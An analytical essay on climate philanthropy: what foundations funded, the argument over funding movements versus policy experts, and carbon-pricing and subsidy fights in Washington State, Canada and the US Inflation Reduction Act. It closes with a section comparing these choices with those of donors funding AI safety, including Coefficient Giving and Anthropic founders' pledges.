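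The strongest reason to fund more than one approach is that nobody can forecast politics very well, as the surprise of the Tea Party had shown. Several foundations had also paid for work on coal plants and state laws, so they still had active projects after cap-and-trade failed in July 2010. The Sierra Club's "Beyond Coal" campaign became one of the more successful efforts of the following years, helped by cheap natural gas.

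But spreading bets works less well when they interfere with each other. Suppose a bipartisan campaign and a progressive one would each have a 20 percent chance of getting a law passed if it worked alone, but each alienates people the other needs, which cuts both chances to 10 percent. If the outcomes are otherwise independent, funding both costs twice as much as funding one and gives a 19 percent chance that at least one succeeds, slightly lower than the 20 percent chance from funding only one.

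A donor who spreads money widely still has to decide how much to give each approach. Hansen's quotas are one answer and Nisbet's balance between regulation and innovation is another, but the general argument for variety is no reason to prefer either.

### What 19 foundations paid for, 2011–2015

To see whether funders had changed course, Nisbet compiled data on 2,502 grants, totaling $556.7 million, that 19 foundations made for climate and energy work in the United States from 2011 to 2015. He drew the data from foundations' databases, websites and tax filings, and sorted each grant by its main purpose.

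| Main purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Communication, media and public mobilisation | $151.5 million | 27% |
| Renewable energy and efficiency | $140.3 million | 25% |
| Cutting emissions and adapting to climate change | $91.4 million | 16% |
| Farming, land use and ecosystems | $72.6 million | 13% |
| Limiting fossil fuels | $69.4 million | 12% |
| Cleaner transport | $21.0 million | 4% |
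| Other low-carbon energy, including cleaner natural gas | $10.5 million | 2% |

The figures exclude Sea Change, a major funder of the cap-and-trade campaign, because it published too little information, and they are missing three years of ClimateWorks grants. Nisbet also picked some of the 19 foundations because they had an unusual approach, such as opposing fracking, so the shares don't represent all climate giving.

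The clearest change is that foundations almost stopped funding efforts to promote a carbon price. In *Climate Shift*, Nisbet had linked cap and trade to $39 million of grants made from 2008 to 2010. In the next five years, the 19 foundations made four grants to promote cap and trade or a carbon tax, worth about $740,000 in all. They gave $42 million to campaigns against coal, mostly through the Sierra Club, which received more than any other organisation.

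Foundations responded somewhat to Hansen's criticism. They gave about $16 million to make climate policy fairer to poor and minority communities, and another $25 million to help bring renewable energy and efficiency improvements to affordable housing.

Organising gained less than the table might suggest. Much of the $151.5 million paid for journalism, advertising and public education, including $20 million from one foundation to Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection. Grants for mobilisation, activism and organising add up to about $43 million, or 8 percent of all the money. (Some of the anti-coal money also supported local campaigns, so the true share is probably higher.)

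Even that money went largely to big organisations. Of the $23 million for mobilisation on climate change specifically, $10 million went to the Nature Conservancy and $8 million to the Partnership Project, which coordinated the large environmental groups. 350.org, the network that 1Sky had joined, received $1.3 million from its main foundation backer. The campaign against the Keystone XL oil pipeline was the best-known grassroots climate campaign of the period, but the 19 foundations gave only $155,000 specifically for it. Other grants may have funded it indirectly.

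Nisbet overstates how concentrated the giving was. He writes that 20 organisations received more than half of the money, but his own table shows they received $230.4 million, or 41 percent. His article also slightly overstates concentration in the earlier period, when the top 25 groups received $182 million of $368 million, just under half. Concentration may have fallen somewhat, but the two sets of foundations are too different to be sure.

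### More money, in opposite directions

In February 2018 the journalist Marc Gunther asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy what foundations had achieved with billions of dollars of climate giving. He credited them with several successes, including state laws on renewable energy, but concluded that, judged by its outcomes, "climate philanthropy has failed". The federal government was further from acting than ten years earlier, and almost no foundation had published an assessment of its own work.

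Some funders agreed with the critics by then. Justin Guay, a climate programme officer at Packard, told Gunther that funders had been "too technocratic, too top down, and, quite frankly, politically naïve". The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in *Grant Makers Urged to Stay Focused on Climate Change* that many national foundations moved from federal policy to building movements after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, a shift that had begun when cap and trade failed.

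Climate funders disagreed about what kind of movement to build. The billionaire Tom Steyer wanted a progressive coalition to defeat Republicans at the polls, and the Chorus Foundation made ten-year commitments to local groups in places such as eastern Kentucky and Buffalo. Jonathan Pershing, who ran Hewlett's environmental grants, said funders also had to work with the centre and the right. Hewlett supported free-market think tanks that wanted to tax greenhouse gases, and MacArthur paid EDF and the Nature Conservancy to approach Republicans in the states.

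Gunther thought the two approaches were working against each other. Progressive activists generally opposed fracking, nuclear power and new pipelines, and their opposition put off the Republicans whom other grantees were trying to win over. Pershing described the new approach as "mosaiclike", but the pieces of a mosaic have to fit together, and Skocpol had set the same condition for funding several coalitions at once.

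The Citizens' Climate Lobby came closest to joining the two. By 2018 it had chapters in every congressional district, and its members had held nearly 1,400 meetings with members of Congress in the previous year. It asked both parties for a carbon tax with all net revenue returned to households. The plan resembled cap and dividend but set a price on emissions instead of a limit. MacArthur and the Laura and John Arnold Foundation began funding the lobby's educational arm only when the organisation was about eight years old.

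The amounts continued to grow. At a climate summit in 2018, 29 foundations pledged $4 billion over five years, according to *Climate Philanthropy and the Four Billion (Dollars, That Is)* in Issues in Science and Technology. Foundations that had once funded the campaign for cap and trade also gave some support to activist groups. The Packard Foundation's *Sunrise Movement Education Fund* grant record lists $1,145,000 in 2020 and 2021 for the charitable arm of the Sunrise Movement, a network of young activists that campaigned for a Green New Deal. The Hewlett Foundation gave the fund $300,000 in 2021 and $200,000 in 2023, according to an earlier Hewlett record and its *Sunrise Movement Education Fund* (2023).

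Most of this was general support, which let Sunrise decide how to use it, but none of the five grants ran for more than twelve months. The foundations had accepted the argument for funding movements, but not Dowie's and Hansen's argument for patience.

By 2026 some climate-justice groups were reconsidering their own spending. The Solutions Project's *The Narrative Shift* (2026) uses interviews with climate-justice advocates, communication specialists and researchers to examine which investments in climate "narrative" would have the most effect after the 2024 election. Skocpol's warning about advertising without organisation applies here too, because these are investments in messages.

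### The case for small expert groups

Not every adviser thought funders should move towards organising. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, and Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, try to work out where an extra dollar does the most good. Both recommended the Clean Air Task Force, whose policy specialists lobby for neglected technologies such as carbon capture and advanced nuclear power. For a time, Giving Green also recommended Sunrise's education fund.

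Founders Pledge's climate lead objected in early 2021, in the discussion of *Why I'm concerned about Giving Green*, a post on an online forum for effective altruists. The objection was not that activism is useless. Its author had once been a youth organiser for Friends of the Earth, thought that the rise of climate activism had probably done good, and agreed that Sunrise might have been "a great philanthropic bet" four years earlier. The argument was about what more money would achieve in 2021:

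1. Sunrise was no longer short of money. Its funding had grown about fortyfold, and it had the support of a whole wing of the Democratic Party.
2. More activism might not help in that Congress. The deciding vote in the Senate belonged to Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat who liked carbon capture and disliked the Green New Deal.
3. More activism might do harm. It could deepen the partisan divide, push Biden towards executive orders that courts might strike down, or draw attention away from technologies that progressives disliked.
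4. The United States produced only about 15 percent of the world's emissions, so policies that made clean technology cheaper everywhere could matter more than national targets.

An example with invented numbers shows why the third point matters. Suppose an extra $1 million for activists has a 30 percent chance of preventing 10 million tons of emissions and a 20 percent chance of causing 10 million tons more. On average, it prevents 1 million tons. If the same amount given to policy experts has a 20 percent chance of preventing 10 million tons and no real chance of doing harm, it prevents 2 million tons on average. So a donor can reasonably think that activists are more likely to succeed and still fund the experts.

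The evidence that activism was well funded is weaker than the rest of the argument. It comes from a September 2020 ClimateWorks report, which found that foundations spent about $100 million a year on "public engagement" in the United States between 2015 and 2019, or 27 percent of their American climate giving. The Founders Pledge adviser took this as a sign that grants had shifted heavily towards the grassroots since 2011–2015. But communication, media and mobilisation already made up 27 percent in Nisbet's figures for 2011–2015. Spending in these categories had grown along with climate giving as a whole, and only part of it went to organising. The Clean Air Task Force wasn't obviously neglected either, since it ranked tenth among the recipients in Nisbet's figures, with $8.5 million.

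A full-time activist with Extinction Rebellion, a British-founded movement that uses civil disobedience, replied that "public engagement" lumped together the World Wildlife Fund and groups that mobilise people for direct action. Extinction Rebellion's British branch had thousands of volunteers but took in only £46,000 in December 2020. The adviser thought so large a movement would probably have raised more if it had a good use for the money. This argument isn't very convincing, because people with time to give may not have money, and raising money from foundations is a separate skill.

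The activist also argued that laws without broad public support are easy to reverse, citing Trump's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. He or she complained that effective altruists kept declining to fund movements early, then saying a few years later that those movements would have been a great bet. The adviser answered that Founders Pledge did make risky grants, including $250,000 to a small group working on nuclear power, and would have considered funding Greta Thunberg, the Swedish school striker, early on.

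If movements are the best value before they become famous, a donor has to choose among many small groups with almost no track record, most of which will never grow. To do that, the donor needs the local knowledge that Hansen wanted funders to acquire and must be willing to be wrong most of the time.

The value of expert groups also depends on timing. Founders Pledge estimated that the 2020 election made advice on climate policy at least four times as valuable as it would have been in a second Trump term. By the same reasoning, such advice became much less valuable when Trump's second term began in 2025, at least in Washington.

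Giving Green dropped Sunrise from its top charities for the 2021 giving season. Sunrise was reviewing its strategy, and Giving Green could not tell what the group would do next.

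## Later climate campaigns as tests, 2016–2026

Skocpol expected that a broad coalition working with negotiators could pass a climate law, and that people would defend the law afterwards if they could see its benefits. In 2013 there was little evidence to test either claim. Since then, Washington State has fought over carbon pricing four times, Canada has introduced a carbon charge with household rebates, and the United States has passed a large federal climate law, though none of these followed her plan exactly.

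### Washington voters say no three times

The economist Yoram Bauman led the first attempt in Washington State, a ballot measure called Initiative 732. It would have taxed carbon dioxide at $15 a ton from July 2017 and $25 from July 2018, then raised the rate gradually to $100. The state would have used the revenue to cut its sales tax by one percentage point, give low-income workers a refund, and nearly eliminate its business tax on manufacturers. Bauman's group hoped conservatives would support a tax that did not enlarge the government.

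Initiative 732's backers included the state branch of the Audubon Society, the Citizens' Climate Lobby and more than 50 scientists at the University of Washington, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington Carbon Emission Tax and Sales Tax Reduction, Initiative 732 (2016)*. Kaiser Aluminum, Koch Industries and the refiners' trade association paid for the opposition. But the state Democratic Party and the Washington State Labor Council also opposed the measure, as did OneAmerica, which organises immigrants and communities of color. The Sierra Club declined to support it.

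Opponents on the left objected that the measure would reduce state revenue and that none of the money it raised would go to clean energy or polluted neighbourhoods. State analysts expected its tax cuts to exceed the new revenue by about $800 million over six years. OneAmerica's leaders also said that the organisers had "patronized and ignored" people who raised such concerns. By April 2016, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Climate change regulation starts to take shape in Washington State* (2016), revenue neutrality had lost the measure support on the left without winning noticeable support from conservatives. The measure lost that November by 18.5 points, although its supporters had raised twice as much money as the official opposition campaign.

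Jill Mangaliman, who belonged to the Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy, a coalition of unions and justice groups, told Seattle Weekly that the measure failed because it lacked a broader coalition. Two years later, the Alliance could test that view with its own measure.

Initiative 1631 would have charged large emitters $15 a ton from 2020, rising by $2 a year plus inflation. After administrative costs, 70 percent of the revenue would have gone to clean air and energy, 25 percent to water and forests, and 5 percent to preparing communities for wildfires and rising seas. The Alliance brought diverse communities into the drafting early, and Native American tribes played a large part, according to Crosscut's *Washington voters reject carbon fees for second time* (2018). Unions, health workers and racial justice groups campaigned alongside environmentalists. Governor Jay Inslee, Microsoft and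 Bill Gates also backed the initiative. The coalition was close to what Skocpol had asked for, though the measure would have spent the revenue on projects instead of sending people cheques.

It lost by 13 points. The table shows the results and the money raised for both campaigns and for a third vote, in 2024, on repealing a later law.

| | Initiative 732 | Initiative 1631 | Initiative 2117 |
|---|---|---|---|
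| Date | 8 November 2016 | 6 November 2018 | 5 November 2024 |
| Proposal | Carbon tax, other taxes cut | Carbon fee, revenue spent on projects | Repeal of the state's carbon cap |
| Yes | 40.75% | 43.44% | 38.05% |
| No | 59.25% | 56.56% | 61.95% |
| Raised for carbon pricing | $3.0 million | $16.4 million | $22.8 million |
| Raised against it | $1.4 million | $31.6 million | $17.4 million |

The broad coalition won less than three percentage points more of the vote than the narrow one. That gap probably understates what the broad coalition achieved, because it faced more than twenty times as much opposition money. The oil company BP alone gave $13.15 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington Initiative 1631, Carbon Emissions Fee Measure (2018)*. Even so, uniting the left was not enough to win.

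Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2019), in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, compared the 2016 and 2018 carbon tax votes precinct by precinct. Surveys had shown majority support for carbon taxes, but they estimated that the campaigns reduced support by 20 percentage points. Resistance to higher energy prices explained why the average precinct voted no, and ideology explained 90 percent of the differences between precincts. Conservatives preferred the 2016 tax cuts and liberals preferred the 2018 spending, so each design gained votes on one side and lost them on the other.

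In a later version, Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2022) forecast that no other state was liberal enough to pass either measure. The Kleinman Center, an energy policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, concluded from this research that a broad progressive coalition may be the best route to a carbon tax in other liberal states. Even if it is, it would still fail in those states, according to the study's forecast.

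### The legislature makes a deal

Inslee had also tried to pass a carbon tax through the legislature, but the bill fell one or two votes short in early 2018, according to the Carbon Tax Center (2018). That November, voters rejected the fee but gave Democrats larger majorities in both chambers. In 2021 the legislature passed a cap-and-trade law, the Climate Commitment Act, with Republicans opposed.

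The law covers about 75 percent of the state's emissions and aims for a 95 percent cut from 1990 levels by 2050. Companies that emit more than 25,000 tons a year must hold allowances, most of which they buy at auction or from each other. Over a third of the revenue must go to communities with heavy pollution, and 10 percent to tribes. *Voters upheld Washington's major climate law* (Pailthorp 2024) describes a decade of deal-making between Inslee's administration and the groups the law would affect.

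BP also took part in the negotiations. It received some free allowances for its refinery because the legislature accepted that the refinery faced outside competition. It also received financial rewards for making the refinery more efficient. BP's head of government affairs told Pailthorp that the company needed to make those upgrades anyway.

This was much like the bargain USCAP had offered Congress, including the free allowances. But tribes and polluted communities also had guaranteed shares, which gave them a reason to defend the deal. Under cap and dividend, the state would have had no free allowances to offer BP and much less money for the tribes. The state's bill also needed only a simple majority, unlike the federal bill of 2010, and one party controlled the legislature.

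Brian Heywood, a hedge fund investor, soon paid for a campaign to repeal the law and prohibit any future cap-and-trade programme in the state. Inslee had said the law would add "pennies" to the price of a gallon of petrol, but estimates ranged from 20 to 60 cents. In the law's favour, auctions had raised more than $2 billion, which the state was spending on electric buses, ferries and free public transport for young people.

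More than 575 organisations joined the defence, according to Pacific Environment's *Washington Voters Protect Climate Commitment Act* (2024). They included unions, tribes and businesses, and BP was now on their side. The repeal failed by almost 24 points.

The polls in Ballotpedia's *Washington Initiative 2117* give some reason for caution about reading this as the policy feedback that Skocpol predicted. In May 2024, when the pollster described the initiative only as a ban on carbon trading and a repeal of the 2021 law, voters favoured it by 41 percent to 31. In September the pollster used the official ballot title, which included a warning of less money for transportation, clean air and conservation, and voters opposed the repeal by 46 percent to 30. The campaign may explain some of that swing. But it suggests that many people valued the spending only once they were told it was at risk,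 and that warning was on every ballot.

Unsure voters also tend to vote no, as the political consultant Ben Anderstone told Seattle Weekly after the 2016 defeat. A no vote meant rejecting a carbon price in 2016 and 2018 but keeping one in 2024. Washington voters also rejected Heywood's two other measures on the 2024 ballot, on a capital gains tax and a care insurance programme. They did not support every climate policy, though, and narrowly approved a measure against restrictions on natural gas, as Hu had reported they might in *Washington voters uphold the state's pioneering climate law*.

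The defeat of the 2016 tax is the strongest support for Skocpol in this sequence. Its backers wrote it without the groups they needed, and those groups helped to defeat it. The 2021 law gave similar groups a share in advance, and they later defended it. The deal with BP counts against her doubts about bargaining with emitters, since it turned the largest opponent of 2018 into an ally. Nobody can say how much each factor mattered, because the coalition, the policy, the opposition's money and the venue all changed between attempts. The move from the ballot to the legislature was probably decisive for passage, because legislators can trade one group's concession for another's, while a voter who dislikes paying more for petrol can only accept or reject the measure.

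### Canada sends the money back

Canada came closer to testing the cheques themselves. In 2018, Justin Trudeau's Liberal government passed a carbon pricing law with two separate parts, a charge on fuel for consumers and a pricing system for large industrial emitters. The consumer charge began in April 2019 at C$20 a ton in provinces without an adequate scheme of their own, and reached C$80 in 2024.

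The government returned most of the proceeds to households in the same province. The payment depended on family size and location, not on how much fuel a family burned. The policy did not cap emissions, but the payments otherwise worked like the dividend Skocpol had recommended. They were also fairly large. According to the Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025), the last quarterly payment to a family of four ranged from C$220 in Nova Scotia to C$456 in Alberta, which is about C$1,800 a year.

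The government maintained that 80 percent of households got back more than they paid. The C.D. Howe Institute's *From Rebate to Rate Cut* cites a less favourable estimate, in which at least half of households came out ahead in only four of the eight provinces in 2024. Under either estimate, millions of people stood to lose money if the charge ended.

The political scientist Matto Mildenberger and three colleagues wanted to know whether recipients noticed the payments and whether support rose. They surveyed people in five provinces five times between February 2019 and May 2020, and 899 people answered every time. In July 2019, after the first payments, they asked whether people had received one:

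| | Ontario | Saskatchewan |
|---|---|---|
| Knew they had received a rebate | 55% | 75% |
| Average guess at the amount | C$149 | C$268 |
| True average | C$217 | C$444 |

Support for carbon pricing hardly moved. In Ontario it ended within two points of where it started, and in Saskatchewan it rose five points to 32 percent. Party loyalty mattered far more. In Ontario, 75 percent of Liberal supporters backed carbon pricing at the end, against 32 percent of Conservative supporters. In Saskatchewan the figures were 81 and 13 percent.

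Showing people their true rebate did not make them more supportive of the policy. The researchers randomly chose half of 605 respondents in the two provinces and showed them a mock-up of their own tax return with the true rebate displayed. These people raised their estimates of the rebate, but they also became more likely to think that it failed to cover their costs, and this shift was concentrated among Conservatives. This may be because they already overestimated what the charge cost them, and a precise rebate looked small by comparison.

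Switzerland has returned carbon tax revenue to its residents for longer, as a discount on their health insurance. In 2019, 85 percent of Swiss survey respondents did not know they received it. Telling them about the discount modestly raised support for the existing tax, but not for increasing it even slightly.

These results cover the Canadian policy's first year, when the rebate arrived as a credit on one adult's annual tax return and was easy to miss. *Rebate schemes haven't fixed the politics of carbon pricing*, the 2035 Initiative's summary of the research for policymakers, therefore says that rebates had not increased support, "at least not yet". The government later switched to quarterly payments (MoneySense, *What is the Canada Carbon Rebate?*) but had trouble getting them labelled properly, according to Canadian Accountant.

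Making the payments more visible did not solve the problem. Korzinski (2023), research director of a polling organisation, found that the largest group in the affected provinces knew they had received a rebate but felt they had paid more than they got back. By then, disbelief was a bigger problem than ignorance. Kathryn Harrison, one of Mildenberger's co-authors, told Heatmap that people who know there is a tax greatly overestimate its effect. For instance, they blame it for jumps in the petrol price, which a fixed charge cannot cause.

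### Who defended the charge

Conservative politicians campaigned for years to "axe the tax", and several provincial governments fought it in court. Mark Carney replaced Trudeau as Liberal leader and prime minister in March 2025. He immediately scrapped the consumer charge, which his own party had created, calling it "too divisive", as blogTO (2025) reported. It ended on 1 April, and the final rebates went out three weeks later.

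Logg-Scarvell (2025), in *Backlash Against Carbon Pricing in Australia and Canada*, found that politicians led the backlash and that no specific grassroots defence of the charge emerged. That is slightly too strong, since a volunteer group, Citizens' Climate Lobby Canada, had campaigned for the policy. Its *Post-Mortem on the Loss of the Carbon Rebate* lists disinformation first among the causes and cites more than $1 million of misleading advertisements on Meta's platforms in 2024. The advertisements may have done some harm, but $1 million is tiny compared with the rebates. If rebates that large had created committed supporters, it should have taken more than this advertising to defeat them.

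The industrial system, which was designed around the concerns of emitters, kept enough support to survive. Logg-Scarvell notes that many big companies came to accept it, and some even argued for keeping it, because it gave them certainty and took account of foreign competition. Skocpol would have expected something closer to the reverse, with more support for the part of the policy that paid households, which in fact had few defenders.

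Canada's experience supports her view that a policy needs organised backers, since its carbon price had almost none and was scrapped. It also counts against the hope that cheques will produce those backers. But the Canadian government never tried the combination she proposed, in which unions, churches and other groups campaign for the dividend first and then defend it. The case is also hard to interpret because inflation was high, Trudeau was unpopular, and people paid the carbon price every time they filled the tank but received the rebate only four times a year.

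Logg-Scarvell thinks that clearer communication about the rebates helped Canada's carbon charge outlast Australia's. Australia also compensated households, through tax cuts and help with energy bills, but failed to connect the help to its carbon price, and conservatives repealed the scheme after winning the 2013 election. Communication may have played a part, but the simpler explanation is that Canada's Liberals stayed in power for six years after their charge began.

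### Subsidies instead of a cap

The climate law that Congress finally passed in August 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act (IRA), did not cap carbon emissions. It gave tax credits to companies that built clean power plants or made products such as batteries and solar panels, and to households that bought electric cars or heat pumps. *Same old story with a different ending*, a study of the people who make American climate policy, attributes its passage amid continued polarisation to a compromise that subsidised clean energy without punishing fossil fuel interests. (There was one notable exception, a fee on methane from oil and gas facilities.)

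Organised groups had influenced the agenda before the bill existed. The Sunrise Movement had made the Green New Deal a demand on Democratic candidates, and one of its founders sat on the climate task force that Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders set up in 2020 to unite the party. Unions wanted clean energy jobs to pay well. Under the final law, large projects generally had to pay prevailing wages and employ apprentices to receive the full credit, five times the basic one. Environmental justice groups secured grants for polluted neighbourhoods. The law also gave larger credits for investment in "energy communities", places that had depended on coal, oil or gas.

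But these groups did not win the last vote Democrats needed. With 50 Senate seats and the vice president to break ties, Democrats could pass a budget bill only if none of their senators defected. The holdout was Joe Manchin of West Virginia. According to Breakthrough Journal's *Stop Trying to Make "IRA 2.0" Happen*, progressives insisted that a pressure campaign would bring Manchin round to a much larger bill, Build Back Better, but it never did. Manchin negotiated the IRA in private with Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, so the article exaggerates when it says Manchin alone wrote the bill.

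City Journal, a conservative magazine, describes a softer approach to Senator Manchin than the activists'. Schumer took him to an Italian restaurant for a "Pasta Summit", and Biden's economic adviser Brian Deese went zip-lining with him in West Virginia. More than 2,000 organisations lobbied on the measure.

Schumer and Manchin announced their deal on 27 July 2022. The Senate passed the bill by 51 votes to 50 on 7 August and the House by 220 to 207 five days later, with no Republican votes. Most observers of American climate politics were surprised, Bang recalls in *US climate policy in flux*. Reconciliation was easier to use than it would have been in 2009, because tax credits clearly affect the budget, whereas a cap on emissions might have broken the Byrd rule.

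The IRA's passage fits an inside-outside strategy, but a looser one than Skocpol had in mind. Activists helped make climate change a priority for the Democratic Party, and two senators then wrote a law the party could pass. Without the activists, Democrats might have used their one chance on something else. But organisers are also supposed to put pressure on the deciding senator, and in this case private bargaining succeeded after pressure had failed.

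### The rollback of 2025

The law's supporters planned to protect it by giving Republicans from the places that received its investments factories and jobs to defend. DeSmith's *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* quotes Alexander Gazmararian, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, as saying that the investments were concentrated in "red and purple swing states where they were supposed to matter most".

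In January 2025, after Donald Trump had won the presidency and Republicans had won both chambers of Congress, *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) identified 32 House Republicans who might oppose a full repeal, based partly on how much of the law's money was flowing into their districts. The Republican majority was so small that a handful of these members could have blocked any bill.

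Republicans wanted to extend the 2017 tax cuts, and ending the energy credits would offset a little of the cost. Phenomenal World (2025) put the saving at about $50 billion a year, against $350–400 billion of lost revenue. In May the House voted 215 to 214 for a bill that all but eliminated the credits. The Senate passed a milder version by 51 to 50 on 1 July. The House accepted it two days later by 218 to 214, with only two Republicans voting no, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

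The forecast was about full repeal, so those two votes don't quite refute it. Republicans with clean energy investment in their states did influence the negotiations, according to Phenomenal World, and some credits survived. But nearly all of these members chose their party's main tax bill over the credits.

Under the 2025 law, the position in December 2026 is as follows:

- The credits for buying electric cars ended on 30 September 2025, and the main ones for improving existing homes ended that December.
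- Wind and solar projects had to start construction by 4 July 2026 to keep the old timetable. Those that start now must be running by the end of 2027 to qualify.
- Nuclear, geothermal and battery storage projects can still get the full credit if they start by the end of 2033, subject to limits on their ties to China and a few other countries.
- The credit for carbon capture remains, as do most of the credits for manufacturing, though the one for wind turbine parts ends after 2027.

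The technologies that kept their credits mostly had friends among Republicans or in established industries.

### Why the factories won so little gratitude

Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026), in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, offer the best evidence on what went wrong. They point out that a project can win support for the politicians behind it only if voters notice it and know whom to credit. In 2024 they surveyed 5,026 adults, measured how far each lived from new clean energy projects, and compared people within the same state.

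People who lived closest to a new project were more than six percentage points more likely to report seeing one than those who lived farthest away, though only 27 percent of all respondents had seen any. But they were no more likely to hold Biden responsible, and the surveys were large enough to rule out an effect of more than about seven points. Forty-nine percent of respondents gave their governor much of the responsibility, and 41 percent gave it to Biden.

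The researchers then collected public statements about 327 manufacturing projects. Governors commented on 17 percentage points more of them than the Biden administration did. Republican governors spoke about 59 percent of the projects in their states and never credited Biden. Companies thanked a wide range of people, especially state and local officials, perhaps because they expected to outlast any one president. Biden's own officials mentioned the 2021 infrastructure law, which had Republican votes, more often than the IRA. Even a resident who followed these statements closely could have concluded that the governor had brought the factory.

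The researchers acknowledge that their survey may have favoured governors by asking who was responsible for clean energy "in your state". They also did not test whether Biden boasting more would have helped. It might have made the projects more partisan and less welcome in Republican areas.

Some evidence points the other way. *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (2026) compares energy communities, where investors could claim the larger credits, with other places. Support for renewable energy policies rose in the energy communities from 2023, including among Republicans. The two findings are compatible, because someone can come to like wind farms without knowing that a federal law helped pay for them, and so might see no reason to call a representative about a tax bill.

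This is a problem for Skocpol's account of policy feedback, but the IRA is not the kind of law she recommended. She wanted the government to pay citizens directly, whereas most of the IRA's money went through private companies. Gazmararian and colleagues think any feedback from such subsidies is more likely to work through organised interests than through voters, since businesses know which tax credits they receive and can lobby to keep them. The provisions that survived in 2025 seem consistent with that. The rollback also supports Skocpol's older argument about Republicans, who voted with their party even where local investment gave them a reason not to.

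It is hard to draw a firmer conclusion because Congress cut the law back less than three years after passing it, when many of the factories were unfinished. Among the manufacturing projects in the survey, proximity made a detectable difference only for plants at least partly operating, so much of the investment had not yet had time to build support. The 2025 bill also combined cutbacks to the credits with tax cuts that Republicans badly wanted, and a separate vote on the credits might have gone differently.

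## Donors worried about AI face the same choice

Catastrophic-risk donors fund work to prevent civilisation-scale disasters. Those who focus on AI mostly fear that someone will use a powerful system to build a biological weapon, or that people will lose control of such systems. In 2026 they are in much the same position as the climate foundations were in 2007. Their giving is growing quickly, a few organisations influence where much of it goes, and their advisers disagree about whether to rely on experts or build wider support.

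### One large funder asks for company

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the biggest funder in the field. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

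Most of the large grants it describes pay for research. Coefficient has also supported policy experts at think tanks such as RAND and the Center for New American Security, and it recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving publicly asked other donors to join it. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that a group's sources of money matter in policy work. A right-of-centre group is more credible when its donors are also right-of-centre, and some conservative groups that might do useful work are a poor fit for Good Ventures. Many grantees also want less than half of their money to come from any single source, so each dollar from someone else lets them accept about one more from Good Ventures.

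The call also compared AI with climate change, putting climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what donors gave to AI safety and security in 2024. (Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 would alone bring the ratio below 15 to one if climate giving had stayed the same.) Coefficient told new donors that it could usually find them grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. That is an adviser's own estimate, but the best grants Good Ventures turns down are plausibly better than the last ones it makes.

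ClimateWorks' founders had wanted to pool money behind one plan. Coefficient said it normally advised donors on their own giving instead, and hoped those donors would correct its blind spots. But a month later it set up funds that other donors could join, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported. (Transformer is a news site about AI policy, and Coefficient is its main funder.) Across all its causes, Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, over twice as much as the year before, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. If new donors mostly follow its recommendations, the field will gain donors but few new opinions, which is what Betsy Taylor complained about with the climate funders.

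### Churches, families and film-makers

The Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, spends more visibly on reaching the public. Three of the eight grants listed in its *2025 Grants* went to groups well outside the usual AI safety circle. One supports a faith-informed initiative in Utah, and another pays for digital content on AI risk from HITRECORD, which makes films and television. The third supports a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project at the Institute for Family Studies. Most of the other five pay for research, professional networks or policy careers.

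The institute also runs a national advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", which Future of Life Institute's *Our work* describes as the start of a movement. The institute has gotten faith leaders, actors and national security staff to sign a statement against unsafe superintelligence. Famous signatories can make a cause look respectable, but Skocpol would point out that they don't keep calling senators' offices.

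Some possible allies have their own funders. Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations concerned with labour, the arts, education, democracy and security, plans to spend more than $500 million over five years, according to MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for the AI Now Institute, which works on AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and the same amount for a civil liberties group. Donors worried about catastrophic risk therefore don't have to fund all of a broad coalition, but they can't expect to set its agenda, just as the large climate funders couldn't set 1Sky's.

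### A windfall from Anthropic

The largest new source of money is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and went public on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation AsiaOne reports.

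Little of this money is available yet. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the company matches employees' gifts at up to three to one. But the founders' pledge isn't binding, and its value depends on the share price. Transformer estimated that value at $37.8 billion in March 2026. Much of the money may go to global health, animal welfare or other causes. Still, 1 percent of the founders' pledge would be about as much as Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in all of 2026.

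Unlike the climate foundations, donors worried about AI can pay for lobbying and election campaigns, and some already do. By March 2026, Anthropic's staff had given $401,250 to four candidates who favour AI regulation, and the company had supported Public First Action, which backs such candidates.

The money also creates a conflict of interest that Hewlett and Packard did not have in 2009. Anthropic's employees would be funding campaigns to regulate the industry that much of their wealth depends on. According to Transformer, they are unlikely to give much to groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most advanced systems. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts it from the companies. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing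 to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. Elmore has an obvious stake in the matter, but a coalition that depends on these donors would have trouble proving her wrong.

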